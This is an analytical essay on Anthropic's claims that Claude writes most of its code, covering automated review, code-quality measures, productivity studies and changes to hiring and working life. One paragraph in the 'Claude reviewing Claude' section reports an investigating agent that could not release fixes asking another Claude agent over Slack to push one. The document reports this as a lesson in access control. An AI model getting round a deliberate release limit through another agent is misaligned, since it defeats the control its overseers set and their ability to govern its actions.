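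Anthropic also says its engineers wrote the code behind those incidents, so the retrospective test mainly shows that Claude can find people's mistakes. Claude now writes most of the code, and it may be worse at finding its own mistakes.

More review isn't always better either. InfoQ reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of automated review overnight, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. Bugs in old code are worth knowing about, but an author who has to fix every one nearby may never finish, especially since each fix can introduce a new bug for the next round. According to paddo, the team's reviewer now stops after three rounds and prompts the author to reconsider the approach.

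In March, Anthropic charged customers an average of $15 to $25 for each automated review. At those prices, reviewing 30,000 changes a day would cost $450,000 to $750,000 daily. Anthropic's own costs are presumably lower, and reviews of trivial changes are cheaper. Clinton expects the total cost to grow as the company produces more code, but the cost of each review to fall.

### Claude reviewing Claude

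*Claude Reviewing Claude* criticizes the use of Claude for all of the AI reviewers. Five agents voting on a bug are less reassuring if they all tend to miss the same things.

The author also uses AI models from other companies to review code, and checked five weeks of logs. In 51 cases, one of these models reviewed a change after Claude. In 45 of those cases, it found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. One of the serious bugs counted a customer's refund twice after a payment service timed out.

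These results are less striking than they look. The 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one very large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 cases. The author ran Claude at medium effort, and some of the code changed between the two reviews, so Claude had no chance to catch some of the bugs. There was also no second review by Claude for comparison, and a second review often finds something new even when the same model does it.

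The author's tests of how models write code are more direct evidence of shared blind spots. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts, while a Google model passed them every time, so more attempts by Opus might not have helped. But this is one example, and a model that makes a mistake when writing code might still recognize it when reviewing.

Clinton takes nearly the opposite view. Each review agent at Anthropic has a narrow task, and Clinton argues that such agents "do not share biases and blindspots". That claim is too strong. An agent that starts fresh and looks only for security problems is less likely to accept the reasoning of the agent that wrote the code. But if the model lacks information about how a particular payment service behaves after a timeout, a narrower task won't supply it.

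Some checks don't depend on Claude's judgment. Anthropic also uses conventional scanning programs that look for known kinds of security flaw, and tests pass or fail regardless of how a model assesses the code. Tests offer less protection if Claude wrote both the tests and the code from the same misunderstanding. Osmani recommends testing with randomly generated inputs, which reduces this risk.

Human review has also stopped an action that the automated systems let through. Clinton describes an agent that investigates failures and can write a fix but isn't allowed to release it. After a model upgrade, the agent messaged another Claude agent on Slack, unprompted, and asked it to push the fix. The fix may have been fine, but the agent had got around a limit that Anthropic set on purpose. Clinton's lesson was to limit what agents can access, including through other agents, instead of relying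 on the instructions they're given.

### Is Claude's code as good as a person's?

Anthropic's June article defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. It cites the falling rate of corrections and the 76% success rate on open-ended tasks as evidence that Claude's code works. It relies on staff opinion to show that other engineers can understand and build on the code.

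Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code at the company in late 2025 and about equal to it by mid-2026. Anthropic acknowledges that its staff don't all agree, but it doesn't say how many hold each view. In a highlighted sentence in the same article, Anthropic says as fact that the two are equal, without mentioning the disagreement, and that it expects Claude's code to be "strictly better within the year".

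In late 2025, many staff considered Claude's code inferior, and Amodei made his Davos remark only weeks later, in January 2026. The engineers he quoted may have disagreed, or they may have found it quicker to improve mediocre code than to write good code themselves, but either way they had a reason to keep editing.

Staff may also find it harder to judge whether code is easy to understand when fewer of them read it. The Claude Code team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase, InfoQ reports. This is common in large projects, where each engineer usually knows only some parts well. But code review used to spread that knowledge, which Wang names as one of its two purposes, along with finding faults. An Anthropic employee quoted in June described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". People will need to understand the code if they have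 to repair it without Claude.

### The comparison of agent-written and hand-written code

Wilmers and colleagues tested quality by comparing code that agents wrote for a person with code that person wrote by hand in the same month and folder, rather than by asking for opinions. If the best engineers used agents most, their skill would make agents' code look better in a simple average. Comparing each person with themselves avoids this problem, and using the same folder avoids comparing, for example, a payment system with a web page.

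*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* lists the signs of poor quality that the researchers counted:

- the share of code that someone deleted within 90 days
- the share that someone deleted to fix a bug
- explicit reverts
- new comments that switch off warnings from a linter, a program that checks code for likely mistakes
- new notes such as "TODO" or "FIXME", which mark unfinished or faulty work
- tests marked as flaky, meaning that they sometimes fail for no clear reason

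They found no difference in how often agents' code and people's code was deleted or reverted. Suppose an engineer at the shop merged 600 lines from an agent and 200 handwritten lines in the same folder one August. If colleagues had deleted 60 of the agent's lines and 20 of the handwritten ones by the end of November, the deletion rate would be 10% for both.

This is better evidence than the staff's opinions, because it records what happened to the code. If agents were producing a lot of code that broke immediately, engineers would probably have reverted more of it. But these measures miss some faults. Engineers won't delete a line because of a security hole they haven't found, and badly written code can survive for years in a feature that no customer uses. Deletions also don't always indicate faults, because engineers delete good code when they redesign a product.

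The researchers published the study on 16 October, so only code merged by about 18 July could have been in the codebase for a full 90 days. The comparison therefore can't show how well the newest code will last.

The way people choose work for agents is a bigger problem. If staff still kept the difficult tasks for themselves, as many did in 2025, agents got the easier code within each folder, and an equal deletion rate would mean that Claude did worse than people would have done on the same tasks. But by 2026, some engineers may have been writing only tiny corrections by hand and giving agents everything substantial, in which case an equal rate would be impressive. Comparing code from the same person, month and folder doesn't show which happened.

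The comparison includes only people who write code both by hand and with agents, so it leaves out the engineers Amodei was talking about. People who still write some code by hand may supervise agents more closely or use them for different work.

It also describes code after all the checks. Claude reviews changes by both people and agents, and authors can fix the problems it finds before merging. An agent's first draft could therefore be much worse than a person's and still end up with the same deletion rate. Measuring the finished code is reasonable because customers care about it, but the result shows that the whole process works, not that Claude writes code as well as an engineer.

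If each engineer merges eight times as many lines and the same share of them is faulty, there are eight times as many faulty lines to find and fix. Anthropic's engineers would need better checks to keep the number of faults from rising.

By the Claude Code team's own figures, the number of pull requests it merged more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. The number of reverted pull requests may have risen or fallen, because Wang gives only minimums for both changes. For example, if the team had merged 1,000 pull requests in June and reverted 5% of them, it would have reverted 50. With 2,000 pull requests in September and a rate of 3%, it would have reverted 60.

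The fall in the rate is still encouraging, since Claude writes about 90% of the team's code and the fall suggests that faster work didn't make each change more likely to fail. But small changes are usually safer than large ones, so the rate would also drop if the team merged many more small fixes. The rate also misses some failures, because the team sometimes switches off a faulty feature or adds a correction instead of reverting the original change. Wang says the team tracks incidents as well as reverts, which helps catch those failures.

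### Faults in Anthropic's own products

Failures that customers or outsiders can see are a useful check on Anthropic's internal figures. ITPro's *Anthropic says 'code review has become a bottleneck'*, on the launch of the automated reviewer, noted that security researchers had found critical flaws in Claude Code the month before. Past incidents show that serious bugs also reached claude.ai.

ITPro doesn't say whether Claude wrote the flawed code. Claude probably did, since it wrote about 90% of Claude Code. To conclude that Claude writes less secure code than people do, one would have to know that its share of the flaws is larger than its share of the lines.

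If Claude wrote 80% of a company's code and caused 80% of its incidents, its code would be as reliable per line as the code people wrote. If it caused 90% of the incidents, a line of its code would be 2.25 times as likely to cause one as a line written by a person. Anthropic already attributes merged lines to Claude, so it could make a rough comparison by doing the same for the lines behind its incidents. Some failures would be hard to assign, such as when two sound pieces of code don't work together or when Claude follows a badly worded request.

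A product can also get worse without any obvious bug. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* cites tracking by Margin Lab, which found that Claude Code's performance on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) fell by 4.1% over 30 days in January 2026, the month of the Davos meeting. WinBuzzer doesn't identify a cause, which could be a change to the model, a fault in the program around it, or ordinary variation between runs. The decline is therefore weak evidence about the code Claude writes for Anthropic. But the engineers who had stopped writing code depended on the same tool, so a decline in its performance could affect all their work at once.

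## How much more do Anthropic's engineers get done?

Anthropic's engineers almost certainly get more done with Claude than they would without it, but the company's figures for the gain range from 50% to eightfold. The figures cover different periods and groups of staff, and most measure code rather than finished work.

### Five figures for the gain

| What increased | When | Compared with | Size |
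|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged per engineer per day | When the engineering organization adopted Claude Code | Before adoption | 1.67 times |
| Productivity, by staff's own estimate (average in a survey of 132 engineers and researchers) | August 2025 | Working without Claude | 1.5 times |
| Output, by staff's own estimate (median of 130 research staff) | March 2026 | Working without any AI | About 4 times |
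| Lines merged per engineer per day | April to June 2026 | 2024 | 8 times |
| Commits per engineer | About mid-2026 | December 2025 | 5.1 times |

The first two figures are from the 2025 study of Anthropic's staff. Staff reported a 50% gain, up from the 20% they recalled for a year earlier. Anthropic says the 67% rise in pull requests roughly corroborates the 50% figure. The count of pull requests doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But no comparison group went without Claude Code, so the 67% includes the effect of anything else that changed at the same time.

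Responses also varied widely around the 50% average. About one respondent in seven reported a gain of more than 100%. Others said they spent much more time on the kinds of task they used Claude for, often because they had to clean up or understand its code. Some of the extra time went into useful work, such as more thorough testing. For most kinds of task, people reported spending a little less time and producing a lot more.

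In the March 2026 poll, research staff estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic calls the median answer, a fourfold gain, plausible but expects that the true gain was "somewhat lower". Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and developers are known to overestimate how much AI helps them. The jump from 1.5 to 4 can't be read as a trend, because the March poll included only research teams and was about a much stronger model.

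Anthropic gives two baselines for the eightfold rise in merged lines, comparing the second quarter of 2026 with 2024 in one part of the article and with "2021-2025" in another. If engineers merged 100 lines a day through 2024 and 200 a day in 2025, the five-year average would be 120, and eight times that would be 9.6 times the 2024 level. Anthropic probably meant the years up to the start of 2025. In that case, the two baselines are the same if, as Anthropic says, output per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024.

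The commit figure comes from the October 2026 study by Wilmers and colleagues. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* gives it as 5.1 times the level of December 2025, while Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a fivefold rise over six months, so the data probably run to about June. Many people take time off in December, and starting from a low month makes the increase look larger, although the researchers smoothed the curve, which should reduce the effect. Anthropic also tripled in size within a year. If the new engineers committed more code than the existing ones, the average would have risen even if nobody sped up.

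Even for one engineer over one period, the choice of unit can make a large difference. Here is an invented week for an engineer at the online shop, before and after taking up Claude Code:

| Merged in one week | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 5 | 10 | 2 times |
| Commits | 10 | 50 | 5 times |
| Lines | 500 | 4,000 | 8 times |

Claude saves its work more often than the engineer did, so each pull request now contains five commits instead of two. It also writes longer code and more tests, so each pull request has 400 lines instead of 100. The shop's customers get twice as many improvements, although the engineer's total lines of code have grown eightfold.

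Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. It also says it doesn't reward people for how many lines they write, so they have no reason to pad their code. But Claude can write long-winded code even when nobody wants it to.

A note by Kwa (2026), published by METR, examines how much more a researcher at Anthropic would get done if the eightfold rise in lines of code were real. If each line is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, all of Kwa's economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Kwa presents this as a personal opinion and says that others at METR disagree. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that lines are as good and as concise as before. If Claude uses three lines where a person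 would have used one, an eightfold rise in lines is equivalent to only about a 2.7-fold rise in human-written code.

In August 2026, Anthropic doubted that AI had made its research twice as fast. That doesn't necessarily contradict Kwa or the poll, because each person can get much more done without the company's research speeding up as much if researchers still have to wait for experiments.

Most of the growth in code seems to have come after Davos. If lines and commits rose at the same rate, an eightfold rise since 2024 and a fivefold rise since December 2025 would put December's output at about 1.6 times the 2024 level. This estimate is rough because the two series end on different dates, but Anthropic also says growth accelerated in 2026. So when Amodei described engineers who had stopped writing code, Anthropic's engineers as a group were probably merging less than twice as much code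 as they had before Claude Code.

### Engineers who took up agents and engineers who hadn't

A rise in the company's average can't show how much of the increase the agents caused. Wilmers and colleagues came closer to measuring the agents' effect by comparing the 192 engineers who had adopted agents with the 74 who had not, using a method called two-way fixed effects.

To illustrate the method, suppose Ana adds 1,000 lines of code a month before she starts using agents and 3,000 a month afterward. Ben never uses them, and his output rises from 2,000 to 2,500 lines a month over the same period. Ana ends up only 500 lines ahead of Ben, which understates the change because he used to write twice as much as she did. Her own increase is 2,000 lines, which probably overstates the effect of the agents because something raised Ben's output too.

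A fixed effect for each person removes lasting differences between people, such as skill, by comparing each person with their own usual level. A fixed effect for each month removes whatever affected everybody at once, such as a holiday or a company-wide deadline. In the example, that leaves Ana's increase of 2,000 lines a month minus Ben's 500, or 1,500.

Wilmers and colleagues found that output rose after engineers adopted agents. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* describes a large increase in code added, while a Chinese summary by Tencent Technology describes a rapid, statistically significant increase in commits. Neither gives the size of the increase. The same people produced more after they adopted agents, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic's engineers are producing more code only because the company hired better people.

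But the engineers chose when to start using agents, and fixed effects can't correct for that. Perhaps Ana started in the month she moved from planning a new product to building it. She would have written much more code that month anyway. Comparing her output with her usual level doesn't remove the effect of the move, and neither does comparing it with Ben's, because he didn't change projects.

Dating adoption from the first month with at least five agent sessions may make this worse. An engineer who spends a month in meetings is unlikely to reach five, while one with a lot of code to write can easily do so in a day. That first month will therefore tend to be a busy one for coding, whether or not agents help. This is less of a concern if the increase lasted for many months, because a burst of work would have faded.

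The measured effect could also be too small, because engineers counted as non-adopters could still use agents up to four times a month. Or it could be too large, because those engineers may have spent more time reviewing the adopters' code and so written less of their own.

The researchers acknowledged these limits. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes their warnings that "tool adoption is not random" and that "More code does not necessarily mean better code or business impact".

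Two of the researchers, Wilmers and Massenkoff, also worked on Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), which shows why random assignment matters. It reports that social scientists who had chosen to use coding agents produced more research than those who hadn't. The researchers then recruited people who had not adopted agents and gave a random 400 of them access to Claude Code. After six months, this group had started 14% more empirical projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

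Six months is a short time to finish a paper, and social scientists do different work from software engineers. Anthropic's comparison is also better than simply comparing users with nonusers, because it follows each person over time. But an engineer's commits are more like the projects a researcher has started than the papers they have finished.

Results from other companies are smaller than Anthropic's. Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026, as the company rolled out Claude Code and a similar tool from GitHub. Those who adopted the tools merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted all four months of the study. Anthropic's 67% figure also measures merged pull requests. Anthropic's engineers may benefit more because they know the tool so well, or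 the 67% may include the effects of other changes that Savelieva's estimate excludes.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examined 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 companies, comparing companies that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but the gains did not fully translate into more software. Where companies used AI agents, Chen and Stratton attribute the shortfall to code review.

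### METR's trials with and without AI

METR has run the best-known experiment on whether AI makes programmers faster. In the first half of 2025, it recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects. The developers provided 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, mostly an hour or two long, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in a code editor called Cursor.

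Willison (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, quotes the main result that developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Afterward, they believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

The developers' tasks took about 1.5 times as long as they believed. If Anthropic's staff had misjudged their own speed by the same factor in August 2025, their reported 50% gain would have been no gain. The same error would reduce the research staff's reported fourfold gain of March 2026 to about 2.7 times. There is no particular reason to expect exactly the same error at Anthropic, and the rise in pull requests suggests that some of the 2025 gain was real, but the self-reports alone can't establish that.

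In its 2025 study, Anthropic replied that METR's developers had been using AI on tasks that didn't suit it. METR found that AI did worse in large, complex codebases and on tasks that required a lot of unwritten knowledge. Anthropic's staff said they kept such tasks for themselves, so their gains might come from choosing well what to delegate, a skill METR's trial did not account for.

The reply is partly right. METR's developers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add, while many of Anthropic's staff used Claude for work outside their expertise. But METR didn't require its developers to use AI, so they could have done a task by hand whenever they expected AI to slow them down. The trial therefore tested their ability to choose when to use AI, and they chose badly. The reply works only if Anthropic's staff choose better, which is possible given how much they use Claude,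 but their survey answers don't show it.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. In February, METR (2026) reported that the results were an unreliable guide to AI's current effect, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they might have to work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept that condition.

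The refusals probably made AI look less useful than it was. A developer who can finish a day's work in an hour with AI has much more reason to refuse to work without it than one who saves only a few minutes. If the developers who gain the most stay out, the trial will measure a small effect even though AI is helping many people a lot.

Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, criticized posts that claimed METR had found an 18% productivity boost, because METR itself considered the data too compromised to support a reliable result. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

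This gives some support to Anthropic's argument about task choice, because the developers could apparently tell in advance where AI would help more. But 12% is far below the 50% that Anthropic's staff reported, and even the developer with the largest estimated speedup gained only 25%. The 12% estimate also has the same problem with missing participants as the rest of the data.

METR thought developers were probably getting more of a speedup in early 2026 than a year earlier, but *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes it as calling its data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase". Neither trial gives a good estimate for the engineers Amodei described, because the developers in the first used much older models and those who relied most on AI were the least likely to join the second. The first trial's finding about overconfidence is more relevant,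 because a better model doesn't necessarily make people better at estimating how long a task would have taken without it.

### Why instant coding wouldn't make an engineer eight times as fast

Writing code is only part of an engineer's job, which limits how much time a coding model can save. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic calls this limit Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how fast the whole can go. Anthropic says it has already run into this limit with code review.

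Take an engineer who works 40 hours a week and spends 40% of that time, or 16 hours, writing code. The other 24 hours go on meetings, design, review and finding out what people want. If Claude now writes all the code and the engineer spends no time on it, the same work takes 24 hours. Dividing 40 by 24 gives 1.67, so the engineer can do the whole job 1.67 times as fast. (It is only a coincidence that Anthropic measured the same increase in pull requests.)

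The general formula is:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the job that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. If the engineer could write code eight times as fast instead of instantly, p would be 0.4 and s would be 8, for an overall speedup of 1.54. Making coding instant would save only two more hours a week.

The formula also shows how much of the job would have to vanish for a given speedup:

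| Speedup of the whole job | Share of the job that must take no time | Hours left from a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| 1.67 times | 40% | 24 |
| 2 times | 50% | 20 |
| 4 times | 75% | 10 |
| 8 times | 87.5% | 5 |

A fourfold gain is therefore impossible for this engineer if Claude only writes code. Claude would also have to take over 14 hours of other work. That may be realistic for some of Anthropic's research staff, since Claude can also run their experiments, find out why they failed and analyze the results. For an eightfold gain, the engineer would have to finish a week's work, including all the meetings, in five hours.

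Running several sessions at once doesn't raise the limit, because the calculation already assumes that the engineer spends no time writing code. Each week's worth of finished changes still takes the engineer 24 hours of other work. If directing Claude and checking its code adds four hours, the total is 28 hours and the speedup falls to 1.43.

This fits the staff's answers in 2025, when they reported the smallest productivity gains for design and planning, which they mostly kept for themselves. As Claude takes on more of that work, more of the job can speed up, and the possible gain will grow. The 40% is only an illustration, and an engineer who spends more of the week coding has more to gain.

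### Work that nobody would have done otherwise

Amdahl's law assumes that engineers keep doing the same mix of work, but the mix at Anthropic has changed, which helps explain how the amount of code could grow so much more than productivity. In August 2025, Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without Claude. That work included documentation, extra tests, nice-to-have dashboards, and experiments that would not have been worth running by hand. Such work can add a lot of code while taking very little of a person's time.

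Staff used Claude in 59% of their work, so the 27% comes to about 16% of everything they did. If that is also 16% of their output, it accounts for much of the gain they reported. For an engineer whose output rose from 100 units to 150, about 24 units would be new kinds of work. The other 126 would be work they would have done anyway, an increase of 26% instead of 50%. This is only a rough guide, because the survey didn't ask people to divide their output this way.

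The extra work still has some value. Anthropic classified 8.6% of Claude Code tasks in the 2025 study as fixes for "papercuts", small annoyances that engineers would usually put off. Fixing a slow or confusing tool can save everyone who uses it a few minutes a day.

But the time a person would have needed is a poor measure of what such work is worth. If an engineer would never have spent a day building a dashboard, it was probably worth less to them than what else they could have done that day. Once Claude can build it with ten minutes of their attention, it only has to be worth more than what else they could do in those ten minutes. Counting the dashboard as a full day's output would exaggerate the gain.

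## What has happened to hiring, skills and working life at Anthropic?

Juniors make up a much smaller share of Anthropic's new technical staff than they did in early 2025, and employees spend more of their time managing agents and attending meetings. AI probably explains part of the change in hiring, but the published figures can't show how much.

Most of the evidence comes from *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, the October 2026 study that also compared agents' code with handwritten code. Anthropic researchers Nathan Wilmers, Regina Catipon, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory wrote it. According to Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, they used personnel records, logs of agents' activity, calendars, Slack conversations and hiring managers' interview scorecards. They also talked to 17 employees about how their jobs had changed.

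Outside economists rarely see the same person's calendar, code and AI use together. But Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the underlying records, perhaps to protect its staff, so nobody else can check the calculations or try different ones. The interviews covered about one employee in 200, based on Quiroz-Gutierrez's figure of more than 3,500 employees. The interviews can illustrate a change but not show how common it is.

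### Fewer juniors among the new technical staff

Token Runner quotes the main hiring figures from the study:

| Share | Early 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors among new technical hires | 27% | 9% |
| Juniors among all technical staff | 21% | 14% |
| Technical staff among all employees | 61% | 56% |

Anthropic probably employs more junior technical staff than it did in early 2025, even though their share of the workforce has fallen. The company tripled in size in a year, and technical hiring kept growing in absolute terms. If Anthropic had grown from 1,000 to 3,000 employees over the period in the table, its technical staff would have grown from 610 to 1,680, and the juniors among them from 128 to 235.

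The number of juniors Anthropic hires each month matters more to a graduate looking for a job than their share of hires, but it is less certain. Juniors have fallen from 27 to 9 in every 100 technical hires, so Anthropic would have to hire three times as many technical people to take on the same number of juniors. The researchers describe a "slowdown in junior hires", which suggests that it isn't doing so.

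Job postings for juniors fell especially sharply after December 2025, the month after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. In January 2026, when Amodei said in Davos that engineers had told him they no longer wrote code, people in the core technical teams began to talk about needing fewer juniors. By April, engineering and research teams had put less emphasis on hiring at the lower levels.

In an April survey, about one in three managers of machine-learning teams said that AI had led them to hire fewer people, as did one in five managers of software teams. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) describes the first group as "reducing headcount", but a manager can hire fewer people than planned while the team still grows.

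Dominguez reports that juniors still make up about a quarter of new hires outside the technical departments. AI may be limiting the number of clerical jobs, though. Tencent Technology says Anthropic has kept its clerical staff small through agent assistants, automated review and outsourcing. An administrative assistant who built an agent to handle scheduling and sort email said the team had moved on to higher-level coordination and planning.

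According to IT之家's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026), a Chinese news article, Anthropic attributes the fall in the technical share of its whole workforce, from 61% to 56%, partly to the natural growth of business functions as a company expands. The other reason it gives is that nontechnical staff can now make software themselves. Zhou reports that these staff each used AI for coding an average of about twice a month in August 2025 and 90 times a month by the following May. One salesperson spent three or four hours building a dashboard that would previously have taken engineers several days.

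### What managers look for now

Hochstein quotes an interviewee who said that the help Claude gave performance engineers, who make software run faster, "basically overnight changed what we were looking for". Dominguez links the remark to a new model released around the end of 2025.

The researchers used software to classify the comments on interview scorecards going back to 2024. Comments about a candidate's use of AI tools appeared in about 5% of technical assessments at first and 15% later, and rose from about 7% to 28% of nontechnical ones, according to Tencent Technology. For technical candidates, comments on autonomy and judgment grew fastest, while expertise in a particular field took up less of the assessment. One manager expected models to "continue to be jagged", meaning strong at some tasks and weak at others, and so wanted people who could move between fields.

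Some of this may reflect the shortage of juniors. Interviewers will write more about judgment if more of the candidates are experienced, even if their standards haven't changed. But a majority of managers in the April survey said AI had led them to hire for different skills, so the change probably isn't only due to who applied or got through.

Hochstein wonders whether Anthropic will start testing candidates' judgment and autonomy directly. Interviewers usually infer these qualities from coding and design exercises, and he saw no sign in the study that this had changed. A coding exercise is less useful if the candidate will rarely type code on the job, although it may still show whether they can spot a bad solution.

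### Six agent hours for every employee hour

The August 2026 ratio of six agent hours to one employee hour counts only interactive sessions, in which an employee directs the agent. Dominguez reports that the ratio was 19 to one in the research departments. When the researchers also counted agents that run without a person directing them, total agent hours passed human working hours in March.

The researchers calculated agent hours by adding up the running time of interactive sessions, leaving out any wait longer than 30 minutes. They estimated employee hours by multiplying the number of staff by an assumed 40 hours a week. A ratio of six to one therefore means 240 agent hours per employee per week, as if every employee kept six sessions running throughout the working week. If employees actually work 60 hours a week, the ratio is four to one.

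Token Runner's description of the method implies that waits of up to 30 minutes stay in the count. For example, the online shop's engineer might give Claude a task. Claude works for 10 minutes, waits 20 minutes for an answer, works for another 5, and then waits two hours while the engineer is at lunch and in a meeting. The count would be 35 minutes, although Claude was active for only 15.

This could make a big difference, because agents spend about 80% of an interactive session waiting for a person. If they also spent 80% of the counted hours waiting, they would do only 1.2 hours of work for each employee hour. The true figure is probably higher, since the 80% may include long waits that the count leaves out. In the example, Claude spends 90% of the whole session waiting, but only 57% of the counted time.

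An agent can also get much more or much less done in an hour than a person would. It might write a month's worth of tests or spend the hour on an approach that doesn't work. The ratio is a reasonable sign of how heavily Anthropic's staff use agents, but a poor estimate of how many employees the company would need without them.

### Managing agents and going to meetings

Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive Claude sessions between fall 2025 and spring 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarizes a *Guardian* article, treats the 22% as a share of employees' time. The share of their time could be quite different, because sessions vary in length and people also work without Claude.

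Hochstein says meta-work is usually called management. Staff have given agents performance reviews and built an agent to sort the requests that staff receive from other agents. Dominguez says the number of standing instructions staff had written for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year. That is many times more per person, even allowing for the company's growth.

The April survey also asked employees how AI had changed their daily work. About 27% of the answers mentioned greater efficiency, and 20% described a shift "from actually doing work to managing Claudes". The question was open-ended, so others may have gone through the same shift without mentioning it.

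One employee described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything. Some engineers may have stopped writing code because Claude does it better or faster, and others partly because their employer expects it. This makes a high share of Claude-written code at Anthropic weaker evidence of what engineers would choose at a company that didn't make the tool.

Despite the use of agents, the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Growth and hiring in nontechnical roles explain part of the increase, but meeting time also rose 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone. According to IT之家, Anthropic attributes this to the importance of trust and accountability between people. Hochstein reports that the researchers suggest engineers now spend more time on strategy, which takes more discussion.

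Agents have also made private conversations less acceptable. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the researchers describe work in unrecorded meetings and direct messages as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged in an AI-heavy workplace". An agent can use a decision only if someone has written it down where the agent can read it. Writing decisions down improves records, but people may be less willing to ask a basic question or admit a mistake in a public channel.

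Some jobs have changed completely. A product design team used to write short pieces of text such as the greetings on Claude's website. In spring 2026 it began having AI write them, and its members moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees who had been at Anthropic for at least a year were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month of 2026 than in 2025. Anthropic has plenty of new positions to move people into because it is tripling in size. The same changes could lead to layoffs at a company that isn't growing.

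### Keeping the skills to supervise Claude

Engineers need technical skill to supervise Claude well, but may lose that skill by relying on Claude too much, a problem Anthropic identified in its 2025 study of staff. One engineer said that because producing output was now so easy, it was "harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something".

The shop's engineer might object to removing spaces from passwords because they once spent an afternoon finding out why some customers couldn't log in. If Claude had solved that problem in two minutes, the engineer would have saved an afternoon but might not have learned to watch for the mistake. This loss is hard to notice because the engineer doesn't know what they failed to learn.

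Others in the 2025 study were less worried. Some didn't expect to need the old skills again, and many had gained new abilities by using Claude to work outside their own fields. This view has a good precedent, since most programmers can't read the machine code their programs turn into and few suffer for it.

But the precedent applies only in part. A compiler, the program that produces machine code, follows fixed rules and very rarely makes a mistake, so programmers seldom need to check its output. Claude can misunderstand a request or miss a fault, so someone still has to be able to notice when it does. The optimists may prove right if Claude becomes as reliable as a compiler. Until then, engineers need to keep at least the skills they use to judge its work, even if they forget how to write some of the code themselves.

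The study recorded how staff felt about their skills but did not test how well they could still find faults in code. Staff may overestimate or underestimate how much their skills have declined. Anthropic could measure any loss by having the same engineers review comparable faulty programs without Claude once a year.

The risk is probably greatest for people at the start of their careers, who don't yet have the skills that their seniors fear losing. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page quotes an experienced employee in the 2025 study as saying, "More junior people don't come to me with questions as often." A junior employee who asks Claude gets an answer sooner and without interrupting anyone, but a senior colleague might have noticed that it was the wrong question.

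Hochstein worries that if the industry stops hiring juniors, it will eventually run out of senior engineers. Anthropic can avoid this for a long time by hiring people other companies have trained. Those companies can't all do the same, and each has less reason to train juniors if a richer employer is likely to hire them away once they are good.

Experienced staff are uncertain about their own futures too. In 2025, one engineer was optimistic about the short term but expected AI eventually to "make me and many others irrelevant". Zhou reports that 1,334 employees in the October 2026 survey by Sacher and colleagues expected AI to be able to take over an average of 75% of their work by 2030. The average for the US adults surveyed was 28%.

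### A lonelier job

Fiona Fung of the Claude Code team has said that using the tool made the work lonelier (Rogelberg, *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’*, June 2026). She was answering a question on *Lenny's Podcast* about what had been lost with the new way of building software, according to 新智元's *Claude写80%代码，Anthropic工程师却越来越孤独* (2026).

Engineers used to discuss problems with colleagues, sometimes at a shared computer, and learned from each other as they talked. With agents, each engineer can spend most of the day alone, giving instructions and checking results. 新智元 compares this to parallel play, in which small children play beside each other but not together.

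Fung's team now makes time to work together. InternetUA's *Розробники стали самотнішими через ШІ-агентів для кодування* (2026) lists programming lunches, hackathons and shared "maker time", when engineers sit together and watch how colleagues work with AI. Fung says everyone on the team uses Claude differently, so people also learn new methods from these sessions.

An employee in the 2025 study had already described the same loss, saying they liked working with people and found it "sad that I 'need' them less now". Engineers can have more meetings and still feel this loss, because a meeting to agree on strategy doesn't replace an hour of solving a problem with a friend. But the complaint comes from a few individuals, and no one has published data on how many of Anthropic's engineers feel lonelier or whether the lunches help.

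### The critics in the *Guardian*

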